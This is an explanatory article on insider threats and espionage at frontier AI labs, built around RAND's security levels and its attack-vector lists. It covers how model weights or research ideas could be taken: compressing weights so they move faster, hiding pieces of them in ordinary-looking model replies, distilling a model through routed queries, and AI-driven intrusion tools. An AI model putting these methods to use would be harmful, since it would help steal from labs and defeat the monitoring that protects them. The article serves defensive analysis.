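# Insider threats and espionage at frontier AI labs

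## What AI labs have to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other technology firms, they hold trade secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's people, premises or systems, including employees, contractors and suppliers. An insider threat is the harm an insider can do, on purpose or by accident. Espionage is the secret collection of information, usually for a state, and may or may not involve an insider.

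Much of ordinary security is perimeter defence, which uses firewalls, remote-access gateways, door badges and other barriers to keep untrusted people out, but an insider starts with trusted access.

### What a thief gains

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output, and whoever has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on this file because it is the product of everything expensive about making a model: the computing, the data and the technical improvements researchers found. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief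 also needs the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, but a competent engineer may be able to infer it from the file.

Theft also removes a lab's controls on how its model is used. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's lead author, pointed out that a lab can monitor customers only while they use the model through its own service. A thief runs the model elsewhere and can retrain it to remove the refusals the lab built in. Rodriguez raised the objection that a better model will soon make the stolen one obsolete. Nevo answered that this matters if the worry is economic competition, though even then a theft might save the thief years. It matters much less for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

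Labs also have to protect their research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, calls these "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others are applied afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it.

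A stolen insight helps the thief build better models, and it may keep its value over several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose ideas are one year out of date needs nearly three times the computing to reach the same performance. But an insight is not a working model, and the thief needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into one. A criminal gang could use stolen weights fairly quickly, but could do little with a training method except sell it.

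Source code is the text of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to customers. It overlaps with insights, since the same training method may exist as code, in a design document and in the memories of the people who devised it. Stealing the code gives a thief a working implementation as well as the idea. A full training pipeline can be tens of thousands of lines long, too much to memorize, so a thief has to copy it.

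Infrastructure designs describe, for example, how a lab connects its chips, divides a training run among them and keeps the run going when hardware fails. They can save a rival time and money in building a computing cluster. They can also help someone steal the weights later by showing where the weights are stored and which systems can access them. RAND excluded source code and infrastructure from the scope of its 2024 report, so the scales described below measure only the protection of weights.

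### Five kinds of insider

The people who might let any of this out have little in common except their access.

- A careless insider intends no harm. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and over 30,000 internal messages, because an access token opened more than its creator intended.
- A self-interested insider takes material for personal benefit, like an engineer who copies training code before leaving to found a competitor.
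- A recruited insider agrees to work for an outsider, for money or out of conviction. Ana Montes passed US intelligence to Cuba from 1985 to 2001, after Cuban officers noticed her open criticism of US policy in Central America and approached her.
- A coerced insider acts under threat. Ukrainian intelligence officers are the example RAND gives: Russia stands accused of threatening to kill their families unless they spied for it.
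- A planted insider arrives with the theft already in mind, under a false identity. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners got into the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that record keystrokes.

A planted insider can use their real name. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge and steered him into the British secret service under his own name. People can also move from one category to another. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a recruiter may begin by asking for small favours that nobody would think serious and later threaten to report them, turning a willing helper into a coerced one. Carelessness draws less attention than these threats, but RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent.

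### Spies, thieves, leakers and whistleblowers

Insider theft can be state espionage or commercial theft, depending on who receives the material and why the insider hands it over. In state espionage, a government or someone acting for it receives the material, and the government usually wants the loss to stay unnoticed. Commercial theft is done for profit, and the material goes to a competitor or to a new company the insider plans to start. The two are hard to tell apart when a company has state backing, or when a thief steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

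Leaking to the press means giving a journalist information that the lab wants to keep private. The motive may be public interest, a grievance or vanity. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or the company's board. A whistleblower may also go to a journalist, and the disclosure is then both a leak and whistleblowing. The content of a disclosure usually distinguishes the two better than its recipient does. For example, an employee can warn that a lab skipped a safety test without handing over weights or a training method.

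Recruiters exploit this confusion to get employees to commit espionage without realizing it. An intelligence officer can hide their role, and Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris how a false story can match what the employee already believes. If an employee wants AI labs to be more open, the officer may pose as a journalist who will report responsibly on what a model can do. The officer may tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft is a way to remove the companies' financial incentive.

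Leaked material can also become available to everyone at once. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand the attacker class with the same number. The figures below follow these definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

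| Level | Attacker class (OC) | Rough size of one operation | What the matching security level (SL) should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stop most untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but far more access | Likely stop syndicates or insiders |
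| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stop most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built up over decades | Plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording in the last column is deliberately weaker towards the bottom. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

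RAND puts insiders in OC3 with organised crime, even though a disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang have very different skills. It groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same and many of the defences overlap. In both cases the lab has to assume that its first barrier has already failed, since an insider has a login and a gang may have a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender does not yet know about.

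SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have no assurance against threats from its own staff.

### An insider with a state behind them

An insider in RAND's OC3 class acts with their own resources. The classes are cumulative, however, so an OC4 attacker has everything available to the lower classes, including insider access, as well as intelligence officers, technical specialists and legal cover. A researcher who works for a foreign intelligence service is therefore an OC4 or OC5 problem, even though they have the same access as a disgruntled colleague.

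An insider backed by a state is harder to defend against than one acting alone. An insider who knows where the weights are may not know how to remove them unnoticed, but a state can supply that expertise. A state may already have the computing and engineers to use what the insider takes, whereas a lone thief has to find a use or a buyer for it. A state can also divide the work so that the insider does very little. The Stuxnet operation, which used malware to damage Iranian centrifuges, illustrates the effort involved. According to Yahoo News reporting that RAND cites, the operation used several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device.

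States can also choose their insider. A hostile service can search the whole staff for someone with debts, a grievance or relatives within its reach, and then put pressure on that person. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a lab chief who trusts 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure of each. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. The calculation also treats each employee's honesty as fixed, so it doesn't account for a state targeting the most vulnerable employees.

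### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors against model weights, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to obtaining them. A real operation would probably combine several. Four of the list's nine categories, containing 15 vectors, are broadly conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights. Another five vectors are specific to AI, including distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's outputs to copy its capability without taking the weights.

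Of the remaining vectors, three involve nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps, and seven involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from planted USB devices to a military takeover of the building. Three more are supply chain attacks, and the last five fall under human intelligence.

Human intelligence is the only category of attack defined by cooperation from insiders. Bribes and cooperation, extortion, and candidate placement each require an individual who works for the attacker, willingly or not. The other two methods work through the institution. In an organisational leverage attack, an investor or partner might promote a collaboration that happens to give outsiders access. With organisationally approved access, some or all of the lab's leaders knowingly agree to it. Both still require someone inside to grant access, though in a leverage attack that person may mistake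 it for an ordinary business decision.

People play a part in more than five of the 38 attack vectors. Social engineering works by tricking an employee, and an infected USB stick left in a car park works only if someone plugs it in. Attackers usually cross an air gap, the physical separation of a secure network from the internet, using storage devices that staff carry back and forth. Suppliers with access to a lab's data are a separate vector, but they also count as insiders. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insider threats are part of many of the categories and deserve significant effort.

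However, the 32 people interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible the human intelligence vectors are, and only two of them were insider threat specialists. The cases RAND cites for these vectors come from intelligence services, armed forces and other industries, with none from an AI lab. Nevo acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that human intelligence has a much weaker open research community than cybersecurity, and he could not tell them how often attackers place their own candidates in a company.

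## What network defences stop, and what an insider bypasses

Someone attacking a lab over the internet starts with no access and has to gain it in stages. Network defences make each stage harder to complete or easier to detect. An employee already has much of the access the attacker is trying to gain, so they never have to get past several of those defences.

### A break-in from outside

The attacker first needs a foothold, meaning control of a device or account inside the lab's network. They may get one through a flaw in internet-facing software, or by sending a message that persuades an employee to open a file or type a password into a fake login page. A firewall filters traffic between networks and blocks connections to services the lab never meant to expose. It has to leave open the services the lab does offer, such as a remote-access gateway or the interface through which customers use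 a model, so the lab must also fix flaws in that software quickly. The office firewall does not cover the devices that staff use when working from home. RAND traces the breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, to an employee's personal computer running media software with a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

Control of one laptop rarely gives an attacker much access, so the attacker looks for credentials (passwords, keys or the tokens that keep a user logged in). Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone, but an attacker can still trick an employee into passing on the code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), therefore urges organisations to adopt phishing-resistant forms, such as a hardware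 key that responds only to the genuine site. A capable group may bypass the login altogether. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, the intruders obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge login tokens, which gave them access to accounts at dozens of organisations.

An attacker with credentials moves from the first machine towards more valuable systems. Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that controlling a laptop in the sales department does not give access to a training cluster. The intruders who exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target got into its network through the heating and ventilation system. Segmentation is meant to block that kind of path by separating building controls from customer data.

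The target may be the storage that holds the weights, a code repository or a staff messaging system. The lab relies on permissions to protect these systems. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its owner's work requires, so the attacker may have to find another employee's credentials and repeat the earlier stages. Encryption protects a stolen copy as long as the attacker lacks the key.

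Finally, the attacker has to send the data out. CISA advises defenders to check outgoing traffic for activity that is unusual for the system, and a transfer of several terabytes to an unfamiliar address is very unusual. A limit on outgoing data can also slow the transfer. Monitoring can reveal an attack before this stage, because failed logins, new connections and disabled security tools all leave records, but somebody has to recognise them as signs of an attack. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that stay in a network long term, go undiscovered for years.

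The attacker has to complete every stage of the operation, so the lab can end it by stopping any one stage. This is the main reason to build defences in layers.

### The same steps for an employee

A researcher who decides to copy the weights of a model they work on does not need to break into the network or steal credentials, because the lab has already given them a laptop, an account and a badge. Multi-factor login does not stop them either, because they are the authorised holder of the hardware key.

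Segmentation still keeps the researcher out of projects they do not work on, and in a lab that applies least privilege strictly, few researchers could open the raw weight files at all. Within the researcher's own project, however, the lab has already granted the access the job requires, so the researcher can reach the target with an ordinary file request.

Taking the data out is the one stage that remains much the same for an insider. It is a serious obstacle to stealing weights because the file is so large. A research idea may not require this stage at all, because the researcher already knows the idea from work.

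Monitoring is weaker against an employee because the security team has to detect a bad intention behind a normal action. A login from an unknown device in another country is suspicious in itself, but a researcher who opens training code to steal it looks the same as one who opens it to work. In a hypothetical lab where 1,000 employees each make 200 requests a day to sensitive systems, monitoring software that wrongly flags one request in a thousand produces 200 false alarms a day. The security team then has to find a real theft among them, if the software flags it at all. Tightening the settings to catch subtler thefts will usually produce more false alarms as well.

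The employee runs a risk that a foreign hacker avoids. The logs carry the employee's real name, so they can help to prove a theft even if they did not prevent it. The employee also lives, at least at first, where the police can make an arrest.

### Zero trust

The standard response to the weakness of perimeters is "zero trust". In older designs, a device that got onto the office network could reach many systems without further checks. Zero trust checks each request for a file or service, wherever on the network it comes from. The check covers who is making the request, what device they are using, and whether the lab's policy allows that person to have that resource. A request from a known account on an unknown laptop can therefore fail even if the laptop is plugged in at head office.

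RAND asks for some form of zero trust at every level from SL1 to SL4, and SL5 inherits the requirement. It matches each of the first four levels to one stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal). Several experts RAND consulted named zero trust as one of the fundamentals of robust security. Zero trust makes stolen passwords less useful and movement between systems much harder.

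Zero trust does not stop a researcher from misusing legitimate access. If the policy allows the researcher to read the file, the account is genuine and the laptop is in good order, every check succeeds and the system grants the request. None of the checks measures why the person wants the file. RAND's scale reflects this, since SL2 includes the Initial stage of zero trust but leaves insiders out of its threat model. The "trust" in the name refers to trust in networks and devices, and a lab that has removed all of it may still trust its employees a great deal. A stricter policy can limit who may request the file or require a second person's approval, but then the protection comes from the rule about people, and the zero-trust system only enforces it.

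### Routes that never touch the network

An insider can also give information away in conversation, where no log records it. An employee may describe a training method over dinner, or unknowingly fill a gap in the listener's knowledge with a casual answer.

A visible screen can give away more detail than a conversation. If an employee photographs a design document with a personal phone, the lab's records show only that an authorised person opened it. Even if the lab blocks file transfers, USB sticks and personal email, the employee can still take the photograph. Visitors, contractors or a stranger in the next seat on a train can also read a screen.

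A hidden recorder or camera keeps collecting for as long as it stays in place. RAND lists planted microphones and tapped cables as attack vectors, and notes that by 1947 the Soviet Union could listen to conversations from up to 1,600 feet away with a forerunner of the laser microphone. RAND also cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, who identified passwords with high probability, at least in some circumstances, from the sound of typing picked up by a phone's microphone. Malware on an employee's own phone could do this without the attacker entering the building. Somebody usually has to carry in a separate recorder, and if that person later carries it out, the recordings never have to cross the lab's network.

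An insider can pass on ideas, plans and passwords by speaking or taking photographs, but cannot copy terabytes of model weights that way. Many experts also regard it as infeasible to leak full weights through stray signals such as sound, power use or radio emissions, because these signals carry so little data. But a decryption key is much smaller, and someone who captures one from such signals may be able to read an encrypted copy of the weights obtained by other means.

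Defences against unauthorised devices on the premises are physical, and a better firewall would not help. RAND's SL3 includes routine, meticulous sweeps for these devices, and SL4 bans them outright.

### An insider working with a remote team

An insider can help a remote team skip the stages that the perimeter makes difficult, for instance by approving a login, connecting a device, or explaining which systems hold the weights and what sets off an alarm. A single small act is also easier to explain away than a large transfer.

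An insider's help matters most where a lab has cut a system off from the internet. The security company ESET, cited by RAND, counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Almost half ran automatically once someone inserted the device. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them.

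An insider may help an attacker without knowing it. RAND describes an attacker who disrupts an important service, expecting that engineers rushing to repair it will connect a debugging device to a system meant to stay isolated. That connection opens a path for the attacker.

An attacker can also use a contractor's access without the contractor's agreement. A China-based group used a login stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check forms. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports a loosely similar incident at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group of users reached the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release through access Anthropic had given to a third-party contractor. Using a model gives an attacker much less than possessing its weights.

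### Remote and insider operations compared

The entries below are qualitative, because espionage has no reliable price list and successful operations tend to stay secret.

| | Remote operation | Insider operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per attempt once the tools exist; very high for a state's top-priority operations | Low if a willing employee turns up; high if a state has to train and place one |
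| Scale | Many targets at once, with repeated attempts | Usually one organisation and a few people, each needing individual attention |
| Risk to the attacker | Operators can stay abroad; discovery may cost them a tool or a way in | The insider risks arrest; a failed approach may alert the lab, though a recruiter can hide behind a false identity |
| What the attacker can take | Whatever the compromised accounts can reach, including weights if the attacker can move the file | Whatever the insider can reach, plus knowledge in memory and conversations nobody wrote down |
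| Traces left | Unusual logins, malware, new connections, outgoing traffic | Normal-looking log entries under a real name; often nothing after a conversation |
| What stops it | Quick repair of flaws, phishing-resistant login, segmentation, monitoring of traffic | Narrow access, approval by a second person, limits on copying, colleagues who report approaches |

### Why the perimeter still deserves the money

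Insiders can bypass much of a lab's network perimeter, but a lab without one would be far more exposed. A remote attacker who fails can try a different flaw the next day without anyone going to prison, whereas an employee who rejects a recruiter may alert the whole company. RAND points out that states can reuse the tools they build, so each additional remote attack costs them much less than the tools did. No intelligence service could recruit insiders as fast as states can run remote operations. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and an FBI director's implied figure of more than 175,000 hackers working for China.

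Ordinary measures also stop a large share of these attempts. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that poor cyber hygiene lay behind most past major intrusions. His examples in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) are default passwords, unencrypted data and missing multi-factor login, none of which takes much ingenuity to fix. Once a lab has fixed them, an adversary has to put more resources into hacking or use people instead, which is slower and puts an agent at risk. Better network security may therefore bring more recruitment attempts, but fewer attackers will have the resources to try.

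AI has strengthened this case by making remote attacks even easier. Agentic offensive frameworks use language models to automate stages of an intrusion, and one of them, ARTEX, became widespread in the second half of 2026. The FBI warned in November that such intrusions had in some cases gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that users needed only "minimal technical expertise" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). The same outlet reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

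Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that these tools widen the range of targets attackers examine closely. Skilled hackers were once scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, he says, but software agents can search anyone's forgotten websites and old code. Frontier labs were already valuable targets, so the larger change for them may be that their suppliers and contractors are more exposed. Roth recommends removing every service, feature and long-lived login that nobody can justify keeping.

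Lohn warns that layered defences break down against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learns where the holes are. CISA holds that layers matter even more now, because AI attack frameworks use the same techniques as before, only faster and more widely. Current evidence favours CISA's view, at least for the tools now in use. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* describes ARTEX as typically bombarding targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. Help Net Security adds that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so they are likely to trip decoys and alarms. Lohn's concern would become more pressing if attackers built agents that probed slowly and quietly.

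### What state hackers can still do

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. Employees discuss their research in messages, so an outsider who reads them can steal valuable ideas without taking the model weights. A lab that puts its strongest protection around the weights may leave those ideas in a system that almost all staff can open.

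In 2024, RAND judged it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. This is a problem for a company that sells access to its models online. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers, and RAND called for new hardware to protect those copies. Its judgement concerns standard tools as of 2024, so purpose-built ones might or might not do better.

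Government networks may have similar trouble. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that China-linked hackers were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Chinese embassy in Washington issued a denial, saying that China opposes hacking and accusing others of spreading disinformation (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*).

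So far, the episode is a suspicion that officials have voiced to journalists. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public sources, and a US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved. The suspected use of ARTEX involved the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and the FBI's alert about ARTEX did not mention these breaches or attribute them to China.

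On the same day, the *Financial Times* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that two people familiar with the matter placed the labs at or just below SL3, but that Reuters could not verify the claim. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put both labs below level 3. Anthropic attributed the assessments to RAND and said RAND had not had access to its systems, so they are outside estimates. RAND did not answer Reuters' questions.

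RAND designed SL3 to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, so even a lab that fully meets it should not expect to withstand state hackers. A lab just below SL3 may not have adequate protection against its own staff either.

### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's capability without breaking in or recruiting an insider. To distil a model, the rival signs up as a customer, sends a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. If the original model explains how it reached an answer, the explanation gives the new model more to learn from.

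Perimeter defences do little to stop a rival from copying a model by querying it, because each query resembles ordinary customer use. The lab instead has to look at how many prompts arrive, what users request, and whether supposedly separate accounts behave alike. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) includes a limit on queries made with the same credentials, but a rival can open more accounts.

Lohn told the commission that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of using the outputs of American models to train Chinese copies. OpenAI gave details to the US House Select Committee on China. In passages quoted by Just Security, it alleged that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation, and had got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers, which pass requests along and can hide their origin. Anthropic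 has made a similar allegation against another Chinese developer, MiniMax, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). CNAS also cites a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, which described "deliberate, industrial-scale" activity by foreign entities based mainly in China.

The labs are well placed to spot such campaigns because they can see their own account records, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. The memorandum states a government's position, not a court's finding after hearing both sides. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months, and Lohn puts it at about half a year. Good research could also explain so short a lag, so it doesn't settle how much distillation contributed.

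It is unclear whether distillation is illegal in the United States. Lohn was not certain that it falls under the main computer-crime statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the law on economic espionage. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. He thought the bill might help make distillation explicitly illegal but might be weaker than its title suggests. Labs have also tried technical countermeasures. Lohn mentions that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

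Model extraction is a separate technique for working out a model's actual weights from its answers. Using ordinary customer access, researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which relates pieces of text to lists of numbers. Experts who spoke to RAND disagreed about how hard it would be to extract a whole model, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible, mostly because little is known about it yet.

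Both methods require the rival to get answers from the model, so a lab can block both by keeping the model from the public, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos. But Lohn observed that China has to steal such a model to learn what it can do. Withholding a model therefore makes hackers and insiders more valuable to anyone who wants it.

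## Why research ideas leak more easily than model weights

Model weights are large files, so a lab can protect them by limiting how fast data can be transferred out. That limit does almost nothing to protect a research idea, which may fit on two pages.

### How an egress limit protects weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so this example uses Mistral Large 4, which has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A two-page description of a training method has about 1,000 words, or roughly 48,000 bits of plain text.

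| Route out | Weights (1.05 terabytes) | Two-page description |
|---|---|---|
| Network at 100 megabits a second | About 23 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Network limited to 1 megabit a second | About 97 days | About a twentieth of a second |
| Conversation | Not feasible | About seven minutes, read aloud |

The slower connection gives the lab about three more months to notice that someone is stealing the weights, but it delays a description of the method by only a fraction of a second. To delay the description by even one day, the lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to about half a bit per second. That would make email unusable, and an employee could still explain the method over the phone.

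When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced more than 100 security measures, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that can block outgoing traffic if the volume looks unusual. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed. To set the limits, it also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. This is Anthropic's own account of protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and it listed better defences against sophisticated insiders as future work.

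An egress limit also applies only to network transfers. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, so an insider who can connect one to the right machine and carry the drive out of the building avoids the limit.

### Compression

The protection weakens if a thief can make the file smaller. Labs already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed versions have to keep working well for customers, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times in this way, cutting the time needed for a theft from months to days. Those figures assume the weights start at two bytes per parameter. The Mistral example starts at one, so the paper's 16-fold reduction would be 8-fold there and would shorten the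 97 days to about 12.

The evidence is much better for the lower end of that range, but it comes from small models. Compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold and then retraining it lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 1.6 percentage points. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model about tenfold lowered its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much data. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the compressed numbers for a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals. They did not fully test how well that model still worked. A thief may not have to move the whole file, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work well after 100-fold compression.

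Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker controls a customer-facing server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this. A language model picks each word partly at random, using randomness that a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If the lab keeps the seed, it can rerun the prompt on a separate, trusted machine and check whether the reply contains words the model was unlikely to choose. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one day.

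Compression can also help the defender, because a lab whose legitimate traffic takes up less space can set a lower cap on traffic without slowing down its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced model answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by asking for a shorter version and compressing the result.

They also tested how much a small model could learn from a larger one through ten yes-or-no answers, which carry only ten bits. Anthropic's Haiku attempted a problem, asked the more capable Opus ten questions and revised its answer. On the easier tests it then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, and on the harder ones 7 to 38 per cent. These figures overstate what the ten bits conveyed, because Haiku did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions instead. On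 one set of school mathematics problems it solved 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus's help, so most of that gain came from the extra thinking.

How much information someone needs depends on what they already know. A researcher at a rival lab who is choosing between two training methods may only need to hear which one worked.

### What RAND counts as an insight

In a peer-reviewed RAND report on protecting research ideas, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights to cover both ideas and their practical implementation. The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes public knowledge about machine learning, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

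Research ideas vary greatly in size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea that changed the field. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing and data, which helps a lab plan an expensive training run. Speculative decoding speeds up a finished model by having a smaller one draft text for it to check. One of the shortest ideas is telling a model to think step by step, which can change how it approaches a problem.

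All of these examples come from published papers. They show how small a valuable idea can be, but they are not evidence that anyone stole one. The ideas labs now keep secret may be less compact.

According to RAND, four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- How complex it is. A few lines of pseudocode are much easier to memorise than a full training pipeline.
- How many people need it for their work.
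- Where it exists, for instance in code, in slides for the company's leaders or only in a researcher's head.
- Whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product.

RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in its workshop said an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

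A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but ideas spread through ordinary work. RAND describes a hypothetical researcher who asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Both actions are normal in an open research culture, but the lab no longer knows how many copies of the recipe exist.

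### How RAND consulted its experts

RAND drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. They included four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence, three in hardware security, and only one each in AI research and AI safety.

Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets for rating which attack vectors were feasible for each of the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, and how well security measures would work against them. RAND combined their yes-or-no ratings into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' estimated capability with the strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or needlessly strict. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later invited comments on a draft from workshop participants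 and people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Asking experts is reasonable when there is little public data, but the ratings describe what they think an attacker could do, not how often it happens. The panel was small, and opinions partly followed professional background. Participants from intelligence work mostly considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some from cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost. Readers cannot check how close the ratings were, because the appendix RAND cites for the full scores discusses compartmentalisation and contains no scores.

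### The 44 attack vectors

RAND lists 44 attack vectors for insights, in the same nine categories as its earlier list of 38 for weights. The right-hand column gives an example of how an attack in each category could expose an idea.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Malware on a researcher's workstation |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | A stolen login that opens a code repository |
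| Undermining the access control system | 2 | A flaw that lets an outsider forge a login |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | An old draft of a paper on unprotected storage |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A coding assistant that shows one team's methods to another |
| Human intelligence | 7 | A former employee who describes past work |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 9 | A microphone hidden in a meeting room |
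| Unauthorised physical access | 9 | A stranger who reads a laptop screen |
| Supply chain attacks | 4 | A contractor with access to internal documents |

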